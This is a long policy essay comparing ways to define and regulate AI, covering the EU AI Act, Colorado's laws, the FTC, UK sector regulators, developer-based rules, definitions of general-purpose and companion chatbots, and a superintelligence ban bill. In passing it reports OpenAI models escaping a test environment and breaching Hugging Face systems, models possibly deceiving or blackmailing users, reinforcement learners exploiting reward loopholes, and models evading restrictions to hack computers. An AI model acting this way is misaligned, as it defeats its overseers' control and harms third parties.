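Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, supports regulating AI according to risk but thinks the EU's AI Act often fails to do so. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he first objects to the Act's definition of AI, which sets no minimum level of autonomy and does not require a system to adapt after release. In his view, it therefore covers almost all software. The Commission justified its proposal by pointing to the unpredictability of machine learning, yet predictable software has to meet the same requirements if companies use it in a high-risk area, which penalises the systems that are easiest to control.

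The Commission's guidelines partly address this. They exclude software that only follows rules written by people, as well as some systems that can infer in a narrow way, such as those that speed up well-established methods of mathematical optimisation. But the guidelines are not binding and they keep expert systems in scope, so Ebers's complaint about predictable software still stands. A better reply is that falling under the definition adds little burden for a company unless its product also has a high-risk use. Someone wrongly refused a loan is harmed just as much when the software is predictable. Predictability does make errors easier to find and correct, and Ebers suggests that the duties are worded loosely enough for regulators to go easier on simple systems.

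His second objection is that a system's high-risk status depends on whether its use appears in a list legislators drew up in advance, not on an assessment of the particular system. This catches harmless tools used in a listed area and leaves other systems almost unregulated, such as robots that chat with elderly people in care but don't qualify as medical devices. Providers must carry out formal risk management only if their system is already classified as high-risk, so the requirement can't reveal hazards in a class of system that the drafters overlooked.

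The drafters also had little evidence for their choices. Ebers notes that the Commission relied heavily on public consultations and that the Commission conceded that solid evidence of harm from AI was scarce. The Parliament and the Council then proposed further bans and high-risk areas with little or no explanation. He considers the categories a political compromise and largely arbitrary, and says the same of the compute threshold for general-purpose models. In his account, France and Germany successfully lobbied to keep the threshold high enough to spare two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

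The European Commission disagrees about the high-risk category. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (May 2026) described the category as limited and proportionate, covering only systems that pose a significant risk of harm or could adversely affect fundamental rights. That describes the aim more than it shows that the lists achieve it. But lists let a company look up its product before building it, a practical advantage that Ebers gives too little weight. If regulators judged every system individually, a small firm might not learn its obligations until late in development, and regulators would need far more staff.

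The Article 6(3) exception exempts some of the harmless tools, in line with *Recital 53* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, though the provider has to justify the exemption. Only an addition to the lists can bring the care robot under the stricter rules, and the Commission has some power to make one. A horizontal law has the same difficulty here as a vertical one, because somebody has to notice the missing class and decide that it deserves stricter rules.

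Ebers also points out that the AI Act applies on top of existing EU law, including the machinery law. Both require human oversight and record-keeping, but the details differ. The machinery law requires data on safety-related decisions, while the AI Act requires logs of events over the system's whole lifetime. Two years later, largely because of this overlap, the EU moved machinery out of the Act's main regime but kept medical devices, another of Ebers's examples, in it.

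Ebers thinks guidelines, standards and the Commission's delegated powers can fix most of the Act's problems, and he does not want the EU to abandon it. In an earlier version of the paper, he acknowledged support from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, but described the research as independent.

### Whether the amendment only bought time

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the amendment changed the deadlines but left the design flaws in place. A company that couldn't comply because no standard existed may still be waiting for one in December 2027.

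Raposo says the standards are missing because they have to work across healthcare, law enforcement and education, and one that suits a hospital may be almost meaningless to a police force. If she is right, the problem lies in the horizontal approach itself, and extra time won't help much. She also doubts that Europe has enough qualified bodies to assess products under several laws at once, and says that only a few frontier developers can tell with confidence whether a model exceeds the compute threshold. Rules this complicated favour companies with plenty of lawyers, which in her view does not protect anyone's fundamental rights.

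Calling the changes cosmetic is not quite fair, though, because the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, gave machinery its own route and strengthened the Commission's AI Office. It also lets assessment bodies already approved under certain product laws check high-risk AI for an initial 18 months while they seek approval under the AI Act. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the Act and a product law together, which partly answers her complaint about one-size-fits-all specifications. But this mainly helps manufacturers of products such as medical devices, and does little for a school or police force using an Annex III system, where her criticism is most convincing.

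Raposo praises the ban on non-consensual intimate images because it dealt with a specific, demonstrable problem, and she wishes the rest of the amendment had followed the same method. Advocates of starting with narrow rules recommend much the same method, although here the legislators could apply it within a broad law.

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado offers a second test. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) recalls that the state's 2024 statute was billed as the country's first comprehensive AI law. However, its main duties applied to high-risk systems used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and education, and were aimed at a single hazard, algorithmic discrimination. The law therefore covered many sectors but addressed a much narrower range of harms than the AI Act.

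Colorado's AI law required developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. It also required risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and gave people rights to notice, correction and appeal, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) explains. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked the legislature to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on a rewrite in their regular 2025 session or in a special session that summer, and postponed the start date to 30 June 2026.

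xAI then challenged the law in court, and on 24 April 2026 the US Justice Department intervened on the company's side. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement. The legislature passed a replacement by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

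Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it covers automated tools that materially influence consequential decisions about consumers. Lawyers differ on how much narrower it is than the law it replaces. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with the earlier law, which regulated all high-risk AI systems, but Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) stresses that the new law still applies broadly to AI in consequential decisions.

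Colorado kept much of the old law's reach across sectors by requiring less of the companies it covers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

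The law's breadth alone does not explain its repeal. Goodwin attributes the repeal to growing concern about over-regulation, but also mentions the Trump administration's campaign to override state AI laws, which threatens narrow laws too. The Justice Department's main argument concerned equal protection and would have applied equally to a discrimination law covering only hiring software. The 2024 law never took effect, so nobody found out whether its assessments would have prevented any discrimination.

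Colorado's experience weakens one argument for legislating broadly, which is that lawmakers should act while the public is paying attention. The state passed its law at such a moment, but the law's duties were not due to begin for almost two years, and opponents used that time to reopen negotiations over it. The EU's duties for high-risk systems have now had a similar delay, and Goodwin lists the political agreement on that delay, reached in May 2026, among the pressures behind Colorado's retreat.

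## The case for rules that do not depend on the class of AI

Colorado's old and new laws both depend more on the decision a company is making, such as whom to hire, than on the kind of AI it uses. Some people would go further and stop sorting AI systems into classes altogether, because they think a system's class is a poor guide to the harm it may do. Some of them would base rules on functions and consequences, so that a lender who discriminates breaks the same law with or without software. Others would apply rules to the companies that develop the most powerful models, whatever those companies build.

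### Rules based on functions and consequences

A technology-neutral law governs an activity or its results without singling out the technology involved. A use-based law may mention AI, but its duties depend on what people use a system for. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) recommends that regulators generally choose their targets this way and rely on technical properties only as a last resort.

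Wang and colleagues start with systems built for one task, such as scoring loan applicants. The developer and the lender both know what the system is for, and evaluators can test it on past cases with known outcomes. Screening borrowers, tenants and job applicants raises much the same concerns, so one set of rules on fairness and transparency can cover all three. The uses of a general-purpose model raise different concerns. If it writes children's stories, the content may be unsuitable, and if it drafts legal documents, it may invent facts or leak client information. A rule for the model itself has to leave out everything that distinguishes these uses. Legislators then have to rely on technical features such as size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often unrelated to the harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

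Bills that ignore differences between classes of AI can impose duties that make no sense for some systems. New Mexico's HB 60 would have required companies to disclose the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output. A lender could do that for a credit score, but a developer could hardly do it for a chatbot's answer.

Technology-neutral rules also give companies less reason to switch methods. Wang and colleagues cite EU legislation on genetically modified crops, which targeted one technique, recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, which still produced commercially useful traits but may carry equal or greater risks. A rule about the safety of new crops, however breeders produced them, would not have given producers this reason to switch.

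Use-based rules can also place duties on the organisation that knows the circumstances. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that nobody can prescribe a fair outcome for a model without knowing its use, and that the organisations deploying it are closer to the people affected. They also want the model's provider to disclose whom it supplies, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects. An employer can test how its own hiring tool treats applicants, but it can't see whether hundreds of other employers using the same model are rejecting the same people.

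### Britain's sector regulators

The UK has relied on something close to this approach. It has no single AI regulator, and CMS's *AI laws and regulation in the United Kingdom* explains that successive governments have asked existing regulators to apply their own rules to AI in their sectors. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* quotes a technology minister, Baroness Lloyd, who told Parliament in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK". The advantage is that a medical device regulator, for example, already knows what an unsafe device does to patients and can act without waiting for an AI law.

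The approach works less well for models that many sectors use. A financial regulator can question a bank about its chatbot, but it may have no authority over the developer whose model the bank bought. Parliament's research office, POST, also reports concerns that regulators lack the staff, expertise and funding to deal with AI. The government has talked for years about a bill to cover this gap. According to RPC's *UK AI regulation* (2026), the bill was meant to target the most advanced models and make companies' voluntary commitments binding, but by June 2026 no draft had appeared.

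In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards. Several concern what happens before a model reaches any sector: how developers train and contain models, how they use them internally, and what safety evidence they must produce before release. The committee also identified the lack of a power to stop dangerous activity. Extra funding for a medical or financial regulator would not fill these gaps.

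The government has begun to seek powers over developers, though not through a general AI law. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a national AI law, arguing that it could cut Britain off from the newest models, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). His objection is about bargaining power, since a foreign developer can respond to a British law by delaying a release, while a hospital has to obey the law to treat British patients.

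### The FTC's existing powers

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is testing how far a technology-neutral law can reach. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices and makes no exception for AI. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* defines deception as a material statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh.

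The FTC has turned from one class of AI to another without new legislation. In September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot makers to report on how their products affect children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025). A year later it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over the safety risks of their products, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). Section 5 of the FTC Act already applied to all these companies, so the agency shifted its attention rather than extending a rule.

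On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). Twelve days later the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A consumer law that predates computers might therefore influence how developers build frontier models.

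It is less clear that the law fits the hazard. Some of the incidents that alarmed the government involved unreleased models. During testing, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The immediate victim was another company, and no customer had bought the models. If OpenAI made misleading claims about its safeguards, the FTC might have a case for deception, which may be why it asked for marketing materials. The ban on unfair practices might also apply because it covers *likely* injury. A public interest law group has already sued OpenAI over the breach, calling its conduct an unfair business practice. But someone would still have to connect a laboratory failure to consumer injury. So far the FTC has only demanded evidence and has not established that either company broke the law.

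A short, general ban also leaves much of its interpretation to the people who run the agency. In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to companies that market AI. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC warned them against steering AI outputs in ways that defeat consumers' reasonable expectations of accuracy and objectivity. In its comments, EPIC (2026) objected that the statement falsely suggests a company could break section 5 by complying with a state AI law. Whichever is right, a company can't look up its duties under section 5 as it can under the EU's lists, and a new FTC chair may interpret the ban differently.

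### Hazards that arise before anyone uses a system

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, argues that use-based law is the wrong main tool for frontier AI. It points out that some dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training. The people who later use the model usually can't detect these traits and may even be the victims. Putting the legal duties on users makes little sense if the worry is that a system might blackmail them.

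Ball and Ramakrishnan also dispute that use-based law is less burdensome. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected access to jobs, loans and other opportunities. It defined a decision so loosely that an employer might have had to write an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such paperwork to discourage companies from trying new uses of AI.

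The Texas example is a good argument against writing special AI duties for a huge range of uses. It is a much weaker argument against technology-neutral law, since an ordinary ban on discrimination in hiring requires no impact assessment for an advertisement. The objection about timing applies to both approaches. Courts and agencies can punish a company after an injury, and sometimes when one is likely, but general law rarely specifies what a developer must do while training a model. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks.

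Wang and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They would allow rules based on technical properties if technology-neutral rules are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. Catastrophic risks might qualify, because regulators can't wait for evidence from a disaster they are trying to prevent. A requirement that image generators filter out sexual deepfakes of real people might also qualify, because users can make such images cheaply and in large numbers before any victim can complain. These exceptions cover much of what frontier model laws are for. The remaining disagreement is therefore more about whether the evidence of a particular risk is good enough than about whether legislators may ever single out a technology.

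They also reply that a hazard often depends on steps that don't involve AI. They call the whole sequence a risk chain. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon needs an idea, then genetic data, then a live organism, which they have to grow, test and spread. Governments can intervene along this chain by screening orders for biological materials and licensing laboratories. Regulators should identify which obstacles their present rules rely on and which of these AI weakens. A model that summarises the scientific literature may leave the main barrier intact if safety depends on control of dangerous materials, but it could be a serious problem if safety depends on journals withholding details of a method.

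This reply is convincing for biological weapons, where the attacker still needs a laboratory. It is much less convincing when a model breaks out of a test environment, because every step may happen on the developer's own computers, where only the developer, or a regulator with authority over it, can intervene in time.

### Rules based on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan see that as a reason to regulate the developer itself, an approach they call entity-based regulation. They compare banks with drug makers. A drug doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each product. A bank's loans and accounts can become risky overnight if it is badly managed, so regulators also supervise the institution. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on how its developer guards, monitors and updates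 it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Only work on broadly capable models counts, so a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection would not be covered. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another amount, count only spending on compute, or combine spending with a test based on the company's models. Some state laws on frontier models now use a developer's revenue as a criterion. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in 2025 that five to ten US companies were producing frontier systems.

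They do not settle on specific duties, partly because they may disagree about them. At a minimum, a covered company might have to disclose how it trains and tests its models, how it guards against sabotage by employees, and whether it has found dangerous new capabilities. A stricter law could require a formal plan for managing risk, independent auditors for the most serious decisions, or a chief risk officer who reports to the board. The strictest version they describe resembles nuclear regulation, with licences and continuous inspection.

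Many of these duties cover things that a rule about individual models would not. A developer might let a rival government steal an important algorithm, or quietly abolish an internal safety committee. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. A regulator who examined each model separately could approve both a very capable agent that lacks secret information about pathogens and an older, weaker model that has it.

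If a law places duties on a company as a whole, a new kind of model needs no new law because the duties already cover everything the company does. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by spending more computation on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, was very good at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold for training compute. A law that covered the whole company would have applied to both models as soon as OpenAI made them.

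The same design avoids a dispute over what counts as a "new" model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust their models, so a law that requires a report for each new model must specify how large a change counts as a new model. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's alternative, the company would report on all its models at regular intervals, and before any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a serious added risk, whether it called the result a new model or an update.

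The duties could also change without new legislation. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, describes a proposal under consideration in the US executive branch for a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would have the force of law. All frontier developers would have to follow them, with appeals going to a supervising agency and then to federal court. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the body that oversees US brokers as an example of regulation that keeps pace with an industry. Critics of the model fear that the industry would control its regulator or that the rules would be stifling.

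### Small firms and openly released models

A company could try to escape a spending test by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few frontier developers, the split would be obvious. That seems right for the largest companies, but it doesn't address developers that really do spend less.

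The spending test relies on dangerous capabilities being expensive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this has been a reasonable assumption because, for several years, developers improved their models mainly by scaling up the first stage of training, which required enormous amounts of scarce computing power and energy. Regulators could see who was buying these resources and roughly predict what the next model could do. If developers find cheaper ways to achieve the same capabilities, a small firm could build a dangerous model while spending less than the threshold.

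Openly released models create a different problem because anyone can copy them and remove their safeguards, and most people who do so will spend far less than $1 billion. The law still covers a large developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a regulator could require safety tests before publication. The Commons committee listed stronger safeguards for irreversible releases among its ten gaps. Developer-based law could require these safeguards from large companies within its reach, but not from a small developer or one in a country that declines to cooperate.

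Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection more seriously than the one about subsidiaries. They say that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, society would still need special rules for the leading developers, whose models would pose new or greater risks. For models behind the frontier, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". Restrictions on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help regardless of who built the model.

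They also don't present developer-based law as a complete system. It leaves out narrow tools, such as software that processes insurance claims, which technology-neutral law handles better. A country could sensibly use general law for harms that occur in use and supervise large developers for hazards that arise earlier. Neither approach would do much about a dangerous model from a small foreign firm until somebody used it.

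### Three questions of fact

A law that avoids classes of AI still needs a defined scope. As the Grok case showed, even a law that treats human and AI posts alike can leave a service out. Ball and Ramakrishnan still have to define a class of developers. Their disagreement with people who would regulate one class of AI and people who would regulate all classes therefore depends largely on the same three questions of fact that divide those two groups.

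One question is whether legislators can define a class of AI so that, several years later, the definition still covers most systems with the hazard and few without it. Both a narrow first law and the tiers of a horizontal law depend on this. Wang and colleagues expect technical definitions to become outdated, while Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the leading companies to change more slowly than their models. If definitions of AI classes remain accurate, there is less reason to look for a substitute.

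Extension matters most to people who favor starting with narrow rules, because they need legislators or regulators to cover the other dangerous classes within a reasonable time. If that rarely happens, the case for broad coverage from the start is much stronger. Technology-neutral law also depends on regulators acting, because general powers protect nobody unless an agency uses them. The FTC took about a year to move from children's chatbots to frontier developers, but that is one case, and it has not yet produced a ruling.

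A narrow law can also look successful while the harm continues elsewhere, if many companies redesign products to escape the regulated class or many users switch to services outside it. Developer-based law has a similar problem if work moves to smaller firms or openly released models. Technology-neutral law gives companies less reason to change their technology to avoid regulation, though they may still move abroad.

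A poor definition does limited damage if a regulator can correct it within months. If the correction takes ten years and another scandal, companies and users have plenty of time to move to systems the definition doesn't cover.

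## Whether classes of AI system can be defined well enough

A court may strike down a law whose definitions are too vague, and a definition that a court accepts may still cover the wrong systems. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019), the legal scholar Schuett drew six requirements for legal definitions from EU law, US law and good drafting practice, then checked whether the term "AI" meets them. He concluded that legislators should not use the term to set a law's scope.

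### Six requirements for a legal definition

The first two requirements are that a definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive. Schuett judges both against the law's objective, so the same wording can suit one law and be far too broad for another. He bases the requirement against over-inclusiveness on the principle of proportionality, which forbids the EU to do more than its aims require, and the one against under-inclusiveness on the idea that a law should achieve its objective.

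A definition should also be precise enough to give a clear answer in each case, and people without expert knowledge should be able to understand it. Both requirements come from the principle of legal certainty. The EU's Court of Justice has held that people must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of ordinary intelligence have to guess at its meaning.

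The last two requirements are matters of good practice. A definition is practicable if people can easily apply it using information they normally have. It is flexible if technical progress does not make it obsolete.

Definitions of "AI" often include too much, leave out too much and lack precision. Some cover any system that can achieve goals in the world, which includes game-playing programs that don't need regulation. The same definitions leave out a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because it does not achieve its goals. Many others compare machines with human intelligence, a concept that is itself in dispute. Schuett finds that "AI" clearly meets only the requirement of flexibility, since some definitions are decades old and still apply.

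Courts cope with vague words all the time, but Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree, that "AI" is close to the extreme, and that leaving the problem to judges only changes who has to solve it. He admits that lawyers from common law countries tend to trust judges with definitions more than civil lawyers like him do.

Another objection is that the EU's AI Act does define AI. Schuett revised his paper after the European Commission published its 2021 proposal for the Act, and he called the proposal's term "AI" an "empty shell" because two annexes, one listing techniques and the other high-risk uses, set the real scope. The final Act only partly supports this view. Its heavy duties still depend largely on the list of uses, but legislators dropped the list of techniques, and the definition itself now excludes software that makes no inferences.

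### Defining a class by the source of the risk

Schuett proposes that legislators decide which risk they want to reduce and then define whatever causes it. He distinguishes three kinds of cause. The first is the technical approach used to make a system, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards and may find loopholes in how its designers award them. The second is the application, such as facial recognition by the police. The third is capability, such as the ability to move objects or to make decisions without human involvement. He rates each kind against the same six requirements.

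| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

All four columns fail on under-inclusion, because a hazard rarely has a single cause. Schuett therefore recommends combining elements. His example is a law that applies to law enforcement facial recognition systems that use supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples.

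Combining elements makes a definition more precise and less over-inclusive, but it can make under-inclusion worse. For example, Schuett's sample law would not apply if a police force bought a facial recognition system trained by a method the law doesn't name. Each condition also gives companies a way to avoid the law if they can build a system that doesn't meet it.

Schuett acknowledges that his ratings are subjective, and the EU's experience casts doubt on at least one. He rates definitions by application as not over-inclusive, yet the EU needed an exception for harmless tools within its high-risk areas. His doubts about how well such definitions would hold up over time look better founded. He expected new applications to emerge, and in 2026 the EU had to add a ban because of "nudification" apps.

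### How twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

Schuett argues that definitions based on capability stay useful longest, but few governments have used them. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen countries and territories and the EU, none of which hosted a frontier developer, so the sample excluded the United States and China. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched for laws, bills, guidance and national strategies and coded them from the original texts. Language models proposed many of the codings, the researchers checked each one, and outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

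The researchers included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised part of it, such as generative AI, and documents that had no definition but contained provisions on risks specific to such models. Definitions of AI in general did not count. The search produced 101 documents, of which 42 contained a definition. Some had more than one, making 52 definitions in all.

Schwab and colleagues then recorded how each definition brings a system into scope, using five mechanisms:

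- The system matches a written description.
- It crosses a numerical threshold for capability, such as an amount of training compute or a number of parameters.
- Someone deploys it in a particular way or place.
- A public authority has formally designated it.
- It produces a particular kind of content, such as text or images.

Seventeen of the twenty jurisdictions had at least one definition. Fifteen of those relied only on descriptions, kinds of content, or both. Only the EU and South Korea also used a capability threshold and a power of designation, and only South Korea added a test based on the context of use. Schwab and colleagues count jurisdictions, not documents, so their totals show which methods governments have tried but not how often they use each one.

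A company can tell whether a rule covers its product by checking a number if the rule sets a threshold, or a register if the rule relies on designation. When the rule describes a class in words, the company has to judge whether its product fits the description, and the same product may fit in one country but not in another.

Definitions based on whether a system generates content have a different weakness. Singapore's framework covers a small tool that generates pictures, but not a model with very general abilities that generates no content. That scope suits a rule about deepfakes, but it is much less suitable for a rule about cyberattacks or loss of human control, where the danger lies in what the model can do. Even so, 27 of the 52 definitions used the term "generative AI" and only eight used "general-purpose AI". More than two thirds did not mention the ability to perform many different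 tasks, which is what defines general-purpose AI.

Many definitions also leave it unclear who has to comply. A duty attached to a model falls on its developer, while a duty attached to a finished system can fall on the company that sells or uses it. Half of the definitions described a model, and only four described a system in the sense used in the AI Act. Eight others used the word "system" but listed the properties of a model.

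Of the twenty binding laws in the sample, fifteen impose duties without defining general-purpose AI. They can do this because most of them add AI duties to an existing regime for organisations that an authority already oversees, such as online platforms or courts. The scope then depends on which organisations are supervised, so the law doesn't have to define the technology. But the AI duty usually keeps the older regime's trigger, so organisations may not have to report an AI failure unless it causes a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction.

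Schwab and colleagues chose their sample deliberately, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. They also drew their list of features of general-purpose AI partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why only the EU's definitions covered every feature. Their results show that governments have not agreed on a definition. But they coded only what the documents contain and did not study what happens when companies and regulators apply them, so the results don't show which existing definitions work.

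### Three definitions of a companion chatbot

American chatbot bills allow a closer comparison because many of them try to define nearly the same product. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 bills in 34 states and three in Congress early in the year. Roughly half of the bills concerned companion chatbots. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), a chart for the same think tank, sorted the companion definitions into three models and summarised the operative words of each.

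The capability model follows California's SB 243 and covers a chatbot that can "simulate social or relational interaction", regardless of how the company markets it.

The behaviour model comes from New York's law. A chatbot falls under it if it does three things: "retaining info on prior interactions", "asking unprompted questions" and "sustaining dialogue on personal topics". In New York's law and most of the bills that follow it, the unprompted questions must be about emotions.

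The intent model comes from the GUARD Act, a bill in Congress. It covers chatbots "designed or marketed to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships".

Legislators have not settled on one model, even within the same state. In Gluck and Fryc's chart, California, Florida, Missouri, Oklahoma, Tennessee, Virginia and Washington each have bills under two models.

### One assistant under three definitions

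Suppose a company sells a general AI assistant that remembers earlier conversations, and advertises it only for office work such as emails, spreadsheets and reports. Some customers also talk to it about their marriages or their loneliness, and come to think of it as a friend.

*AI Companions for Mental Health* (Gennari and Palmieri, 2026) describes how general assistants can become companions through use, even though no one designed them for it. Memory, personal replies and open-ended conversation make an assistant more useful at work and also let people form a relationship with it.

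| Definition | The assistant as first sold | A change that would probably reverse the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (California) | Probably covered | The company restricts it to work topics, so that it can't sustain a relationship |
| Behaviour (New York) | Probably not covered | The company adds a daily message asking how the user feels |
| Intent (GUARD Act) | Probably not covered | The company advertises it as a friend |

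Under the capability model, the advertisements make little difference, because the assistant's ability to hold a personal conversation over many weeks is enough to bring it within the definition. The company's best argument is California's exclusion for business tools, but that covers only bots used solely for business purposes, and this one also discusses people's marriages. The company could take the assistant out of the class by making it decline personal conversations, but customers value those conversations.

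New York's definition requires all three behaviours. The assistant has a memory and will talk about personal matters for as long as the user likes, but it doesn't bring up feelings unprompted, so it isn't covered. It would be covered if a small update made it ask each morning whether the user felt better after yesterday's argument. Removing its memory would then put it outside the definition again, even if it kept asking.

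In a borderline case, a user writes that her father has died, and the assistant offers condolences and asks how she is coping. If a question at the end of a reply counts as unprompted, many ordinary assistants may already meet this part of the definition. New York's law also excludes tools for efficiency, research and internal business use, so the company could argue that the law doesn't cover its product, whatever the assistant asks.

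Under the intent model, advertising the assistant as "a friend who never forgets" could bring it into the class without any change to the software. Removing a product from the class is harder, because the definition covers chatbots that are *either* designed or marketed for relationships. If a company relabelled a romantic companion app as a productivity tool, the app would still be covered because the company designed it for romance. But a regulator would have to prove that, perhaps from internal documents, which is more difficult than showing how the company advertised the app.

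Exemptions make all three definitions less certain. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, one chatbot may handle customer service, answer general questions and hold wider conversations. Many bills exclude customer service tools without specifying whether customer service has to be the chatbot's main purpose.

Gennari and Palmieri prefer a fourth approach, which would look at how people actually use a system and how it affects them. They developed it for medical device law, where both the EU and the United States rely heavily on the use a manufacturer declares. A company can therefore avoid clinical testing by calling its product a companion, even if people use it much as they would use a therapist. Their approach could cover the office assistant because of those evening conversations, whatever the company intended.

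A test based on use would deal with the weakness of the intent model, but it meets Schuett's requirement of practicability less well. The company can't know before launch how many people will befriend its assistant. It might have to monitor private conversations to find out, and the law would still have to specify how many such users are enough for the rules to apply. Such a test may work better for adding duties after release than for deciding who must run safety tests beforehand.

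The capability model seems the safest choice for catching products like this one, but it also covers assistants that hardly anyone treats as a friend. The extra coverage matters little if the duty is to tell users they are talking to a machine or to show a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide. It would matter much more if the law banned minors from every product in the class, so legislators can justify a broad definition more easily when the duties are light.

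### The "precursor" traits in the superintelligence bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, combines a broad capability definition with very heavy penalties. It has not become law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

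The sponsors want to stop developers before they reach that point, so the bill also bans systems with a "precursor" trait. It defines this as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

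Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw models already in use. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are listed traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of the use of AI in research. People could argue about whether this speedup counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill doesn't qualify "automate" in that way.

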